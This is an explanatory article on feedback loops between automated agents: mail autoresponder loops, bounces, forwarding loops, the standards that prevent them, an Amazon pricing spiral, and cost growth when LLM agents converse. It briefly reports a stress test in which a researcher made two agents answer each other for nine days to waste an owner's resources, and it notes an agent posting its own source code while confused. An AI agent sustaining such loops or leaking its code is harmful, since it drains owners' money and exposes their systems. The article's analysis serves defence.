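# Feedback loops between automated agents, from mail loops to conversations between LLM agents

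## What counts as a feedback loop between automated agents

A feedback loop between automated agents is a closed chain of reactions in which one program's output triggers another program, whose output triggers the first again. The programs can be as simple as email autoresponders that answer each other. Bots on Wikipedia undo each other's edits, and agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can converse with each other for days. Once started, the loop needs no further human input and may continue until somebody notices or a resource such as disk space or money runs out.

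The smallest case involves two people, Ann and Ben, who go on holiday in the same week. Each has turned on a vacation responder, a program that answers every incoming message with a note that its owner is away. Just before she leaves, Ann sends Ben a question about a meeting, which is the only message a person writes. Ben's responder replies that he is away until the 14th. Ann's responder answers that reply with a note that she is away until the 20th, and Ben's responder answers her note with the same reply it sent before. The exchange then repeats, because each automatic reply is a new message that the other responder answers.

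Both programs have done what their owners wanted. Ann wanted anyone who emailed her to learn that she was away, and her program sent that notice when a message arrived from Ben's address.

Mail administrators know this case from practice. In *Stopping out-of-office auto-reply mail loops*, Lewis (2004) asked other users of the mail server Exim how to stop the loop that started when one user set an out-of-office reply and then wrote to another who had one too. Young (2002), in *Cascading Autoresponder Loops*, described similar loops between his own autoresponder and systems such as one that opens a support ticket for each mail. He usually received about 300 automatic answers in ten minutes, until he blocked the address. Newcastle University's *Mail loop detection*, a help page for people who run mailing lists, defines a mail loop as two systems that send mail to each other, "neither realizing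 the other is a machine". Neither program checks whether a person wrote the message it is about to answer.

### Terms

An automated agent is any program that acts on incoming messages or changes without a person approving each action. This includes vacation responders but excludes a spelling checker that underlines a word and waits for the writer. The internet standard *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) defines a narrower class, the responder, as a process that answers mail automatically "under some well-defined set of conditions". Besides vacation responders, this class includes programs that send change-of-address notices and virus scanners that write back when they have altered a message.

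Two agents are coupled when one acts on the other's output. A feedback loop needs a closed path, on which one agent's output triggers another's action, whose output triggers the first again. Coupling in one direction is not enough. If a shop's order system mails Ann a receipt and her automatic holiday note goes back to a mailbox that nothing reads, the exchange ends there. The path may run through more than two agents, and they can be of different kinds. Newcastle University gives an example with Sympa, a mailing-list manager that people operate by emailing it commands. A user sends a command, Sympa mails back a report, the user's home-made vacation program answers the report, and Sympa processes the answer as another command and sends another report.

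A reply loop is a feedback loop made of messages that answer messages, like all the cases so far. Ann and Ben's loop is steady, with one message in flight at any time. A storm is a reply loop in which the gain, the average number of further messages each message triggers, is more than one, so traffic multiplies. Evermann (2001), in *mail loops*, reported a storm on a server that ran the list software Mailman. Someone had mailed the server a request and gone on holiday with an Outlook vacation feature that answered every mail twice. Mailman could not interpret the two notes and returned an error message for each, and Outlook answered the two errors with four notes. At that rate, the tenth round brings 1,024 notes. The storm formed even though only Outlook was multiplying messages. Moore uses an older name for a storm, "sorcerer's apprentice mode", after the apprentice who splits an enchanted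 broom and ends up with two.

Agents can also interact through something they share, without sending each other messages. In a revert loop, they repeatedly undo each other's changes to it. For example, one bot on a wiki changes "colour" to "color" wherever the word occurs, and another, which enforces British spelling, changes it back.

In a task loop, agents working on the same job keep sending the work back to each other. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a customer-support system in which one agent drafts replies and a second checks each draft and returns the bad ones with criticism. If the first agent cannot fix what the second objects to, the draft goes back and forth without improving. These agents are of a newer kind than the vacation responder, and how they turn an incoming message into an outgoing one takes more explaining.

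### How an LLM agent takes a turn

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation of it. It processes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word, and the companies that run the models charge by the token. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to choose the next message or tool call at each step. A tool call is a request for an action outside the text, such as running a command, searching the web or sending an email.

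*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a turn. The program around the model first assembles the context, the text the model will read, from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the machine, and the user's message. The model reads the context and produces either a tool call or a message for the user. If it produces a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program runs the command, adds the call and its result to the context, and has the model read the whole context again. If it produces a message, the turn ends and the program waits for the user. Every turn ends this way, though it may include hundreds of tool calls first.

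When the user replies, the next turn starts from the whole conversation so far, including old tool results, so the total amount the model reads grows faster than the conversation itself. If every turn adds 200 tokens, the model reads about 20,000 tokens on the hundredth turn and about a million over all hundred turns, for a conversation only 20,000 tokens long. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. Reusing earlier computation can keep the work of running the model closer to proportional to that length. The context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, also sets a limit. Codex stays below it by replacing a long history with a shorter stand-in, so a full context does not by itself end an exchange.

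The user in Bolin's account is a person, but the procedure doesn't require one. If a second agent takes the user's place, the message that ends each agent's turn starts the other's. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial of LLM agents with their own mail and chat accounts. A researcher told two of the agents to respond to whatever the other posted, and the exchange went on for at least nine days.

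### What wakes an agent

An agent does nothing between turns until an event triggers it, and the kinds of events that trigger it determine which other agents it can form a loop with. The simplest trigger is a message in a mailbox or chat channel. GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, part of the documentation for running agents on the code-hosting site, lists other triggers, such as uploading code, opening an issue (a bug report or a request), or starting a discussion. An LLM agent with an account and the right permissions can also do all of these.

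A timer can also wake an agent. OpenClaw's *Automation*, a manual page for the open-source software on which Shapira and colleagues ran their agents, distinguishes scheduled jobs, which run at an exact time, from the heartbeat, which by default wakes an agent about every 30 minutes for routine checks such as looking at the inbox. A timer helps to close a loop only if the check covers something another agent has written, and the timer's interval then determines how fast the loop runs. Two agents that check their mail every half hour and answer one message each time would send at most 48 messages a day each, few enough that the loop could run for a long time before anyone noticed. It is hard to say how often this happens. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, the timers frequently failed to fire and people started most of what the agents did, so the trial is weak evidence of how timed agents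 behave when left alone.

Changes in files work the same way. Kiro's *How I stopped worrying about ReadMe files*, a post from the makers of a programming tool, describes an agent that updates the documentation to match the code whenever someone saves a Python file. The agent watches code and writes documentation, so its own edits do not trigger it. A second agent that adjusted the code whenever the documentation changed would create a feedback loop.

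Many developers connect their agents through a multi-agent framework, software that passes messages and tasks between several LLM agents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoGen, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK among those in wide use. One agent may assign tasks to the rest, the agents may subscribe to each other's announcements, or they may all read and write a shared store of notes. Anthropic warns about the shared store. One agent writes down a finding, another reads it and adds a follow-up, the first responds to the follow-up, and the two keep using tokens on work that does not converge, even though they never message each other directly.

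### Four lookalikes

Other kinds of runaway activity look much the same from outside, with busy machines and a rising bill. Two checks distinguish a feedback loop between two agents from these. The loop continues when all input from people and other outside sources is cut off, but it stops when one of the agents is removed.

A single program stuck in its own loop also passes the first test, but there is no second agent to remove. Hou and colleagues found an example in Bisheng, an open-source project. Its code calls a model and, whenever the output includes a web search request, adds the request to the history and calls the model again with the longer history. The code sets no limit on the number of rounds and stops only when the output contains no search request. Hou and colleagues call such failures "infinite agentic loops". The term also covers agents that delegate to each other, so their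 findings mix single-program loops with task loops. The difference can be hard to see even for someone watching. Flux, one of the agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues, processed its own chat posts as if a second copy of itself had written them. It posted its source code for the supposed copy to compare, and the confusion lasted about six minutes.

Reasoning models sometimes get stuck in a similar loop on their own, repeating themselves in the intermediate steps they write before answering. Shapira and colleagues cite research that attributes this to self-reinforcing patterns in the text and a bias against steps that are correct but harder. The loop involves no tool calls or messages to other agents. The context window limits its length because it has to hold the model's output as well as its input, whereas two agents in conversation start a new call with every turn.

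Overload by human users fails the first check. If a hundred thousand people try to buy concert tickets at once, the server may well collapse, but the demand comes from the people and ends when they give up. Human involvement can be harder to see. The nine-day experiment grew out of an earlier incident in which two agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages and getting them to write more.

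In a deliberate flood, somebody sends each message, so the traffic stops when the sender does. One of the researchers in the same trial brought a mail server to a standstill by sending about ten mails in a row, each with an attachment of around 10 megabytes. An attacker can also forge a return address so that automatic responders send their answers to a victim's mailbox, a danger that Moore discusses. This is still a flood unless the victim's mailbox also replies automatically. Bad intent does not determine whether an exchange is a loop. A researcher started the nine-day exchange on purpose, to test whether an outsider could waste the owner's resources. It was still a loop, because the agents' own messages kept it going after the opening instructions.

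### The question

Microsoft's *Mitigating mail loops when using auto reply in Exchange 2010* warns that automatic replies to outside addresses raise the risk of a loop that can burden both sides "even to the point of denial of service". Microsoft shipped the feature switched off for that reason. The warning applies even when the feature works as intended. Whether a responder that answers everything is faulty is disputed, and Moore's standard forbids it, but Ann's and Ben's responders followed their instructions. Why do connected automated systems get out of control when each one works as specified?

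## When a loop dies out, persists or grows

Whether a reply loop ends by itself depends mostly on its gain, R, which is the average number of further messages an automatic message triggers. For Ann's and Ben's vacation responders, R is exactly 1.

### Below, at and above 1

Start with one automatic message. On average it triggers R messages, those trigger R × R more between them, and so on, so the expected total is

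T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

If each message triggers R further messages on average, one starting message leads to a total of T = 1 + R + R² + … messages, counting itself. Everything after the first term is R times the whole sum, so T = 1 + R × T, which gives T = 1/(1 − R). The formula holds only when R, the gain, is below 1, because otherwise the terms do not shrink and the sum has no finite value. A gain of 0.5 gives 2 messages per starting message, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. Two chatbots with a 1% chance of ending their conversation at each turn have a gain of 0.99, so they exchange about 100 messages on average. With a 0.1% chance, they exchange about 1,000.

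Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic, with R as the average number of people one case infects. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, give 1/(1 − R) as the mean size of an outbreak when R is below 1, and note that such outbreaks always die out. Individual outbreaks can differ widely from this mean, and so can message chains. If the number of replies to each message follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 0.9, about 41% of starting messages get no reply, while the total number of messages in a chain has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. An administrator who mostly sees single unanswered messages, and occasionally a chain of a hundred, may be looking at one system whose gain never changed.

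When the gain is exactly 1, whether the loop persists depends on whether replies are certain. Ann and Ben's loop persists because both responders always answer. If a coin toss decided whether each message got two replies or none, the gain would also be 1, but the chain would eventually die out, because at some point every outstanding message would get no reply. The average number of messages sent before that happened would be infinite.

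When R is above 1, the expected number of messages multiplies by R with each generation, but a storm can still fail to start. In Arinaminpathy and McLean's model, where chance decides each transmission, an infection with R above 1 dies out early with probability 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of first cases. When R is 2, that probability is one half for a single starting message and one eighth for three. A loop between programs that answer every message can't die out by chance in this way.

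### Three responders on a mailing list

For example, a mailing list might forward every message to all its subscribers, three of whom have responders that reply to the list. Each responder answers every list message except its own. When one person posts a question, the three responders answer it, which makes 3 messages. The two other responders answer each of those, so the next generation has 6 messages, the one after it 12, and so on. The gain is 2. The tenth generation has 1,536 messages, and the total after ten generations is 3 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 3,069.

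The exchange ends if each responder remembers whom it has answered and replies to each sender only once. Moore's mail standard recommends a version of this rule. The person's post again draws 3 replies, and each responder then answers the other two once, which adds 6. By the time those 6 arrive, each responder has already answered the other two, or in epidemic terms is immune to them, so the exchange stops at 9 replies.

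The same count works for any number of responders:

| Responders on the list | Gain without memory | Messages after ten generations, without memory | Total with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3,069 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 118,096 | 16 |

The program is the same in every row. The first responder on a list causes one extra message per post, but adding an identical third one turns a steady loop into a storm. A single responder's settings are therefore not enough to determine the gain. Memory guarantees that the loop ends, but the total number of messages grows with the square of the number of responders. On a list with a hundred responders, one post would still bring 10,000 messages.

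### Gain measured among LLM agents

Moltbook is a social network, opened in January 2026, on which only AI agents may post. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) analysed an archive of about 223,000 comments from its first week. Posts that drew any comments got an average of 5.57 direct replies. Comments directly under a post got an average of 0.153 replies, and comments one level further down got 0.008. Most threads therefore consisted only of a post and direct replies to it.

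Eziz also tried the formula on these threads. He estimated a gain of 0.154 from how few threads reached each further level, and 5.57/(1 − 0.154) gives 6.6 comments per thread, against 6.43 in the data. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope check, and it supports the model less than the close match suggests. Every comment in a recorded thread replies either to the post or to another comment, so there are always fewer replies to comments than comments, and the average per comment is below 1 whatever the agents do. This is true even of the mailing-list storm. After ten generations, its 3,069 messages have drawn 3,066 replies, an average of 0.999, because nobody has yet answered the latest 1,536. The figures for each level are better evidence. Replies nearly vanish after the first level, whereas in a storm the average number of replies per message would be the same at every level except the last.

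### Two prices on Amazon

When the agents in a loop have different gains, traffic is multiplied each round by the product of those gains. In Evermann's storm, Outlook had a gain of 2 and Mailman a gain of 1, so traffic doubled each round (2 × 1 = 2). If Mailman had reported only every fourth error, traffic would have halved each round (2 × ¼ = ½) and the exchange would have died out, even though Outlook still answered everything twice.

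The same multiplication applies to other quantities that agents adjust in response to each other, such as prices. Eisen (2011) describes the best-known case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A biologist in his laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page for more than a week and worked out how the two sellers of new copies set their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

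Each full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they double in roughly three rounds. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds would raise that to $23.7 million, which matches the peak he recorded on April 18.

Neither rule is absurd on its own. If a rival keeps its price at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06, and neither price changes after that. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy. It had far more positive ratings than most sellers, so some buyers might pay extra for the reassurance, and if one did, bordeebook would have to buy the book from someone else and still make a profit. These motives are Eisen's inference, since neither seller explained its pricing.

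Neither program had what Eisen called a "built-in sanity check" on the prices it produced. A price ceiling in either one would have been enough. If profnath's price had been capped at $200, bordeebook's would have settled at $254.12. The used copies on the same page could also have served as a warning. Somebody eventually noticed, and on April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Still following its rule, bordeebook's program then lowered its price to $134.97.

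A price loop can do harm even when its factor is below 1. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would undercut each other by 0.17% at every step and halve the price in about 204 rounds. The price would keep falling towards zero, whereas a message loop with a low gain simply stops. A seller with no minimum price could end up selling the book for almost nothing.

### Delay

Gain determines whether a loop grows. How fast it grows also depends on the delay, the time between a message and the replies it triggers. With a gain of R and a delay of d, traffic multiplies by R^(t/d) in a time t, so halving the delay squares the growth factor over any given period.

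If the climb on Amazon began at about $135, bordeebook's price after the correction, it took 51 rounds to reach the peak. At one round a day, that is about seven weeks, so either seller had plenty of time to look at the page. If the programs had followed the same two rules but changed their prices every minute, the 51 rounds would have taken less than an hour, and the price would probably have reached millions before anyone saw it.

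The delay between software agents can be very short. On Moltbook, comments that drew a reply waited a median of 4.55 seconds, and 88% of first replies came within half a minute. At that speed, the three responders on the mailing list would produce their 3,069 messages in about 46 seconds. Agents that run on a half-hour timer would take five hours, and somebody might well open the mailbox in that time. Threads on Moltbook still stayed short because fewer than one comment in ten drew a reply, and when the gain is low, a short delay only makes the exchange end sooner.

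In a steady loop, the delay before each reply determines the number of messages a day. Young's loops brought him an answer every two seconds, which gets attention. A loop on half-hour timers gives people more time to act but less reason to look.

### Why a steady loop between LLM agents gets dearer

The thousandth note from a vacation responder costs no more than the first. For LLM agents, which usually re-read the conversation at every turn, each turn costs more than the one before, even at a gain of exactly 1. If every turn adds m tokens, the model reads about k × m tokens on turn k. Over n turns that comes to

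m × (1 + 2 + … + n) = m × n(n + 1)/2,

or about m × n²/2. Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, derives the same formula. He works for a company that sells software for shortening what agents read, but the sum is simple enough to check by hand. With 200 tokens a turn, a conversation of 1,000 turns is 200,000 tokens long, and the models have read about 100 million to produce it. The last 293 turns account for as much of that reading as the first 707.

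This growth depends on how the software around the model works. *Green SARC* (2026) proves it for loops that send the full history each time, and compares it with 8,902 logged conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats between people and chatbots. In those conversations, the total rose less and less steeply as the turns went on. The paper attributes this to people and well-behaved assistants not resending everything at every turn. None of the conversations was longer than 45 turns, so they are a poor guide to what two agents do over a thousand. They do show that the square in the formula comes from re-reading, not from conversation itself.

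Caching lowers the bill because the provider keeps the result of processing the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits a growing conversation, since each turn only adds to the end. OpenAI caches by default on the models that support it and discounts the repeated text by up to 95%. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million input tokens cost $4 with Claude Opus 5.5, or $0.20 if they come from the cache. The 100 million tokens in the example would cost $400 without caching and about $20 with it, plus a few dollars for storing new text and for the messages themselves.

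Even with the discount, the cost still rises with the square of the number of turns, so if reading costs a twentieth as much, the same budget pays for about four and a half times as many turns. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published runs by programming agents under nearly ideal caching, with the cache supplying 98.6% of the input tokens. Ignoring the cache overstated the cost by a factor of about seven on average. The number of turns still explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 4% for the average size of the tool results. These were single agents working on code, so the percentages may not hold for two agents in conversation, although the mechanism is the same.

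A slow loop can lose the discount. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, stored text expires after five minutes by default, and each request that uses it restarts the five minutes. If the agents run every half hour, the cache expires before every turn, and the example costs $400 again, or about $500 if each turn incurs the surcharge for storing the whole text. An owner can avoid this by paying more for a one-hour lifetime. A program that writes the current time at the top of every prompt loses the discount however fast the loop runs, because the beginning of the text is different each time.

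Context limits change how token use grows. If the software keeps only the latest 20,000 tokens of the conversation, the 1,000 turns in the example require reading about 19 million tokens instead of 100 million, and once the limit is reached, every further turn requires reading the same number. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) reports that an agent running a series of machine-learning experiments used 1.25 million tokens when it re-read its history at every step and 627,000 when it kept a running state instead. However, dropping or summarising earlier text may remove something the agent needs, such as its owner's instruction about when to stop. Dadhich cites a case in which a summary cut 18,282 tokens to 122 and the agent then did worse than with no context at all.

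The context window is a weak limit on a loop. Anthropic sells million-token windows at its standard price per token, and a conversation that grows by 200 tokens a turn takes 5,000 turns to fill one. By then the models have processed a total of 2.5 billion input tokens, which would cost about $10,000 without caching and $500 with it. The loop ends if the program stops when the window is full, but if the program replaces the history with a summary, as Codex does, the conversation continues at a lower cost per turn.

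### Where the model stops working

Using a single number for the gain means assuming that every message is equally likely to draw a reply. This was not true on Moltbook, where 10.95% of comments got a reply in forums for casual talk and 1.72% in technical ones. Eziz sorted the forums by keywords in their names and warns that the site's ranking, moderation or scheduling could produce similar patterns, so the gap may not reflect the agents' preferences. Still, if content matters even partly, the gain changes as a conversation drifts from one subject to another.

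An average gain also doesn't show how replies are distributed among agents. A gain of 2 could mean that each of a hundred agents sends two replies to a message, or that one sends two hundred and the others none. In the second case, a message that reaches one agent at random has a 99% chance of getting no reply and a 1% chance of getting two hundred.

Growth above 1 can't continue forever either. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) applies the same threshold to groups of LLM agents, where each claim one agent makes may lead others to revise or contradict it. It assumes that the limited number of agents, their context and the depth of the task stop the growth. But a loop can run up a large bill before it reaches such a limit, and a mail storm may end only when the disk is full.

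Changes in the agents themselves are the hardest thing to model. The responders with memory are one example, since their gain fell from 2 in the first generation to 0 in the next. An LLM agent may read the history and decide that the conversation is over, or its owner may give it a new model or account during the exchange. Arinaminpathy and McLean studied a comparable problem, a pathogen that spreads poorly among people until it has adapted. In one simulation, where the adaptations helped only once they were all present, 6,173 introductions from animals died out or stayed small before one took off. Only 0.16% of the outbreaks had more than two cases, so there was almost no warning. Agents don't mutate as viruses do, but a single change in how people connect them can have a similar effect. A mailing list with one automatic responder may run for years without trouble, and its logs won't show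 what would happen if two more subscribers turned on holiday auto-replies.

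## Mail loops: automatic replies that answer each other

Mail programmers have developed remedies over decades for responders like Ann's and Ben's. These remedies rely on parts of a message that most people never see.

### Envelope, header and trail

An email, like a paper letter, has an envelope and contents. The envelope carries a return address and the recipients' addresses, which mail servers use to pass the message on. The contents start with a header, which includes the From and To lines that the recipient sees. The addresses on the envelope and in the header often differ. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), the newest version of the standard for passing mail between servers, tells receiving systems not to infer one from the other. The server that finally delivers the message copies the envelope's return address into a header line called Return-Path, where programs at the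 receiving end can read it.

The return address is for error reports. A server that accepts a message has to deliver it, pass it on or report the failure. If Ann mistypes Ben's address and his server accepts the message before it finds that no such mailbox exists, the server sends a new message, called a bounce, to the return address.

Every server that handles a message adds a Received line at the top of the header, with its own name, the name of the server it received the message from, and the time. Servers must not delete or reorder earlier lines, so a message that has passed through five servers has five Received lines.

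### Three ways to close the loop

A mail loop can form when a responder answers another program, even if that program is not a responder. Suppose a shop sends Ann a newsletter from an address that rejects all mail. Her responder answers the newsletter, and a server returns a bounce. If the responder treats the bounce as ordinary mail, it answers that too. If that answer also goes to an address that rejects mail, Ann's responder receives another bounce.

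Two mail servers can loop by reporting failed deliveries to each other, even if nobody has switched on an automatic reply. Suppose both the recipient's address and the return address on a message are wrong. The recipient's server sends a failure report, or bounce, to the return address. The server there finds no such mailbox and sends a bounce about the bounce. If that is also undeliverable, the first server reports the new failure, and so on.

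A forwarding loop circulates the same message, whereas responders and bounces create a new one at every step. Suppose Ben forwards his office mail to his home account, forgets, and months later forwards his home mail to the office. The next message to either address circles between the two, gaining Received lines on each pass.

Forwarding can also multiply mail. Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, describes a user who wants every message to reach all three of their accounts, and so sets each account to forward to the other two. Every copy that arrives produces two more. If the servers reject a message after 50 hops, the original sender gets 2⁵⁰ bounces, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

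### When a responder should stay silent

Moore's standard for automatic responders was published in August 2004 as number 3834 in the RFC series of internet documents. Its rules use the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. A program has to follow a MUST, can depart from a SHOULD for a good reason, and can choose whether to follow a MAY.

The most general rule, a MUST, is that no responder may blindly answer every message. Besides loops and floods sent to forged return addresses, Moore warns that an automatic answer can reveal that somebody hasn't read their mail lately, and that it confirms to a spammer that an address works.

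Under more specific rules, a responder should not answer a message whose header labels it as automatic, or send the same notice to the same sender more than once in several days. The recommended default is seven days. The second rule is the memory rule that limited the mailing-list storm in the previous section to nine replies. It works only if the responder can recognise the sender, so it fails when a support system writes from a new address for every ticket.

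A holiday responder should also reply only if its owner's address appears in the To or Cc line or one of their variants. A post to a mailing list normally has only the list's address there, so this check alone would have stopped all three responders in the earlier example from replying. However, someone who sends Ben a blind copy may not be told he is away, because his address doesn't appear in the message he receives. Moore considers this acceptable because people rarely use blind copies, and he reports that the check works well in practice.

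List mail often carries other marks, such as header lines whose names begin with "List-" or the older line "Precedence: list". Moore allows responders to ignore messages with these marks but doesn't require it, partly because Precedence was never standardised and programs interpret it differently. Responders may also ignore mail from addresses that usually belong to other programs, such as MAILER-DAEMON, a common sender name on bounces.

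These rules suit a program that answers for one person. A service that people operate by email, such as the list managers in the cases from Newcastle University and Evermann, has to reply to requests. For such services, Moore recommends ignoring extremely malformed requests. He intends this for spam and attacks, but it might also have kept Mailman from answering the holiday notes in Evermann's storm.

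### Where to send the answer

A responder that does answer has several addresses to choose from. Leiba and Haardt (2009), in *Sieve Notification Mechanism*, print a sample message in which Jeff Smith tells a knitting list about his new sweater. The From line names Jeff, the To line names the list, and the return address belongs to a mailbox that collects the list's errors. Jeff could also have added a Reply-To line, which tells people's mail programs where to send their answers, and pointed it at the whole list. If a subscriber's responder answers the post despite the rules above, the result depends on which address it uses:

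| Address used | Where it leads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return-Path | The list's mailbox for errors | The maintainer or the list software gets one stray notice |
| From | Jeff | Jeff gets a holiday note from a stranger |
| Reply-To | The whole list | Every subscriber gets the note, including those with responders |

Moore recommends that personal responders use only the Return-Path address. A person replying to Jeff can see whether the reply should go to him or to the list, but a responder lacks the information to decide. If the Return-Path line is missing, Moore advises administrators to repair the server that failed to write it rather than have the responder choose another address. Bernstein similarly complains about servers that lose the return address and send bounces to the From address instead. On a list, those bounces go to a subscriber like Jeff, who can't remove dead addresses.

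Each answer should also go to one address only, because a responder that writes to several recipients at once multiplies traffic.

### How to label it

Other responders check for a header line named Auto-Submitted. An automatic reply should carry the value "auto-replied", and mail that a program sends on its own, such as a nightly report, should carry "auto-generated". If the value is "no" or the line is missing, a person wrote the message. The idea came from X.400, an older mail system. An earlier proposal to bring it to internet mail had stalled over what Moore calls "non-substantial objections".

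Moore also allows responders to put "Auto:" at the start of the subject line, but only for human readers. Programs should not rely on it, since mail software may translate it into another language, as some already does with "Re:".

Under these rules, the exchange between Ann and Ben takes two messages. Her question has no label, names Ben in the To line and is her first message to him that week, so his responder sends a note marked "auto-replied". Ann's responder detects the label and does not reply. If her responder were badly written and replied anyway, the exchange would end after three messages, because Ben's responder had already written to her that week.

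### A bounce that nobody can answer

Mail servers avoid bouncing bounces by sending them with an empty return address. Klensin requires this of any server that reports a failed delivery, and forbids servers to report the failure of a message whose return address is empty. An undeliverable message can therefore cause at most one bounce. Moore's standard applies the same principle to automatic responders, which MUST NOT reply to an empty return address.

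The disadvantage is that an undeliverable bounce may disappear, although it usually points to a mistake that somebody could fix. Bernstein therefore added a step to qmail, the mail server he wrote. When a bounce fails, qmail sends a "double bounce" to the local postmaster, the person responsible for the server, with a special return address that marks it as the final bounce. If the double bounce also fails, qmail sends nothing further.

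Bernstein's design guarantees that every chain of automatic mail ends, as long as every program in the chain follows the design. It ranks ordinary messages highest, then bounces, then double bounces. Anything a program sends in reaction to a message must have either a lower rank or the same rank and a higher hop count. The chain must end because there are only three ranks and the number of hops is limited. But Bernstein found that some other servers changed the empty return address to one that looked real, so his software discards mail sent to such addresses.

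The two standards differ slightly on holiday replies. Moore allows them to have an empty return address, while Klensin recommends a valid address unless a standard requires an empty one. A programmer can satisfy both by using Moore's alternative, a real return address that is reserved for automatic replies and never triggers an automatic reply when it receives mail.

Network servers that have nothing to do with mail can get into the same kind of loop. Many services answer a message they can't interpret with an error message. If two such servers don't recognise each other's error messages as errors, each error triggers the next. An attacker could start the loop by sending one server a single malformed message with the other's address forged as the sender. Blocking the attacker afterwards wouldn't stop it, because the servers need no further input. For mail queues, Klensin's text forbids error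 messages in response to error messages "under any circumstances", but that rule doesn't cover other protocols.

### Counting hops

A forwarding loop contains no replies, so labels and empty return addresses don't stop it. Instead, servers count a message's Received lines and reject it if there are too many. Klensin calls this method "effective, although rarely optimal" and recommends a limit of at least 100. Some products set it much lower. The default in the mail server Momentum is 20, according to SparkPost's manual page *mail loop*.

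A low hop limit can cause servers to reject legitimate mail. In 1997, Bernstein knew of messages that needed as many as 20 hops. Youngman (2007), in *More intelligent mail loop detection*, reported that his server bounced messages that had already left a loop. Another server had repeatedly passed them to itself, adding Received lines, and his server counted those lines. He asked whether the software could instead check whether it had already handled a message.

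A high hop limit allows more damage when copies of a message multiply. In Bernstein's example of the three accounts, a limit of 20 would still allow about a million bounces, and a limit of 100 would allow more than 10³⁰. He therefore calls hop counting "a weapon of last resort".

His own remedy for forwarding loops is close to what Youngman later asked for. Every program that forwards a message or distributes it to a list adds a Delivered-To line with the address it is acting for. If exactly the same line is already there, the program refuses to forward the message. Because this record is in the message, the server doesn't need to keep one of everything it has handled. If two of the three hosts do this, the message bounces only a few times. If only one does, the other two keep passing copies to each other until the hop limit stops them, but the number of bounces still falls to a few hundred.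 A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains these standards, later proposed a common definition of Delivered-To, partly to detect loops. The draft was for an experimental document, since nobody could be sure that the field would be widely used.

Hop counting doesn't stop Ann's and Ben's responders, because every reply is a new message with a new trail. On a mailing list for the filter program MIMEDefang, an administrator raised the same problem with bounces. Suter (2005), in *Detect mail loops in mimedefang*, replied that some loops might be undetectable in theory but that the hop limit was enough in practice. That answer is reasonable for forwarding loops, but it holds for reply loops only if something else stops them.

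### What changed after 2004

Leiba and Haardt's later standard, which contains the knitting message, updates Moore's. It covers programs that send a notice to another address, such as a phone's, whenever certain mail arrives. These notices must carry a new label, "auto-notified", and a contact address or code for the script's owner, so that recipients can complain. Leiba and Haardt also set up a public registry for further labels.

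Leiba and Haardt didn't expect labels to be enough. They suggest limiting the number of notices, for example to 30 an hour for each user, and concede that any limit will sometimes block legitimate notices and sometimes miss a loop. Two agents that each send a message every half hour would never reach that limit. Leiba and Haardt require administrators to be able to stop such slow loops by hand.

The rules on bounces and hop counts have changed little. Klensin's text consolidates and clarifies the earlier standard without adding new functions. IETF's *Protocol Action* records the text's approval as a full Internet Standard, and IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications* still listed it in the publication queue in spring 2026.

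### Reply-all storms

The best-known mail storms involved people as well as programs. At Microsoft, a developer testing a tool for staff communications had created several large mailing lists, including one named Bedlam DL3. An employee who noticed being on that list wrote to all of its members to ask for removal. Many others replied to everyone with "Me too!", and some replied to everyone to ask people to stop doing so.

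Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004), a recollection on its mail-server team's blog, estimates the traffic at about 15.6 million messages in roughly an hour. The figure assumes that 1,000 of 13,000 members replied, which gives 13 million messages, and that 200 of them had asked for automatic receipts from every recipient, which adds 2.6 million. The post gives the list's size as 13,000 in one place and 25,000 in another. It doesn't name the year, but EmailCloud's *Reply All Disasters*, a much weaker source, dates the storm to 1997.

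People wrote the replies, so the storm fails the first check for a feedback loop, which is whether it continues without human input. The receipts were automatic, but they triggered nothing further. One part of the incident did continue without people, but it was a single program stuck in its own loop. When a message had more than 8,000 recipients, a bug made the program that passed mail between Microsoft's servers crash after sending the first 8,000 copies. When it restarted, it found the message still in its queue, sent the same 8,000 copies again and crashed again. The system took about two days to recover, and Microsoft added a per-message recipient limit to its mail server.

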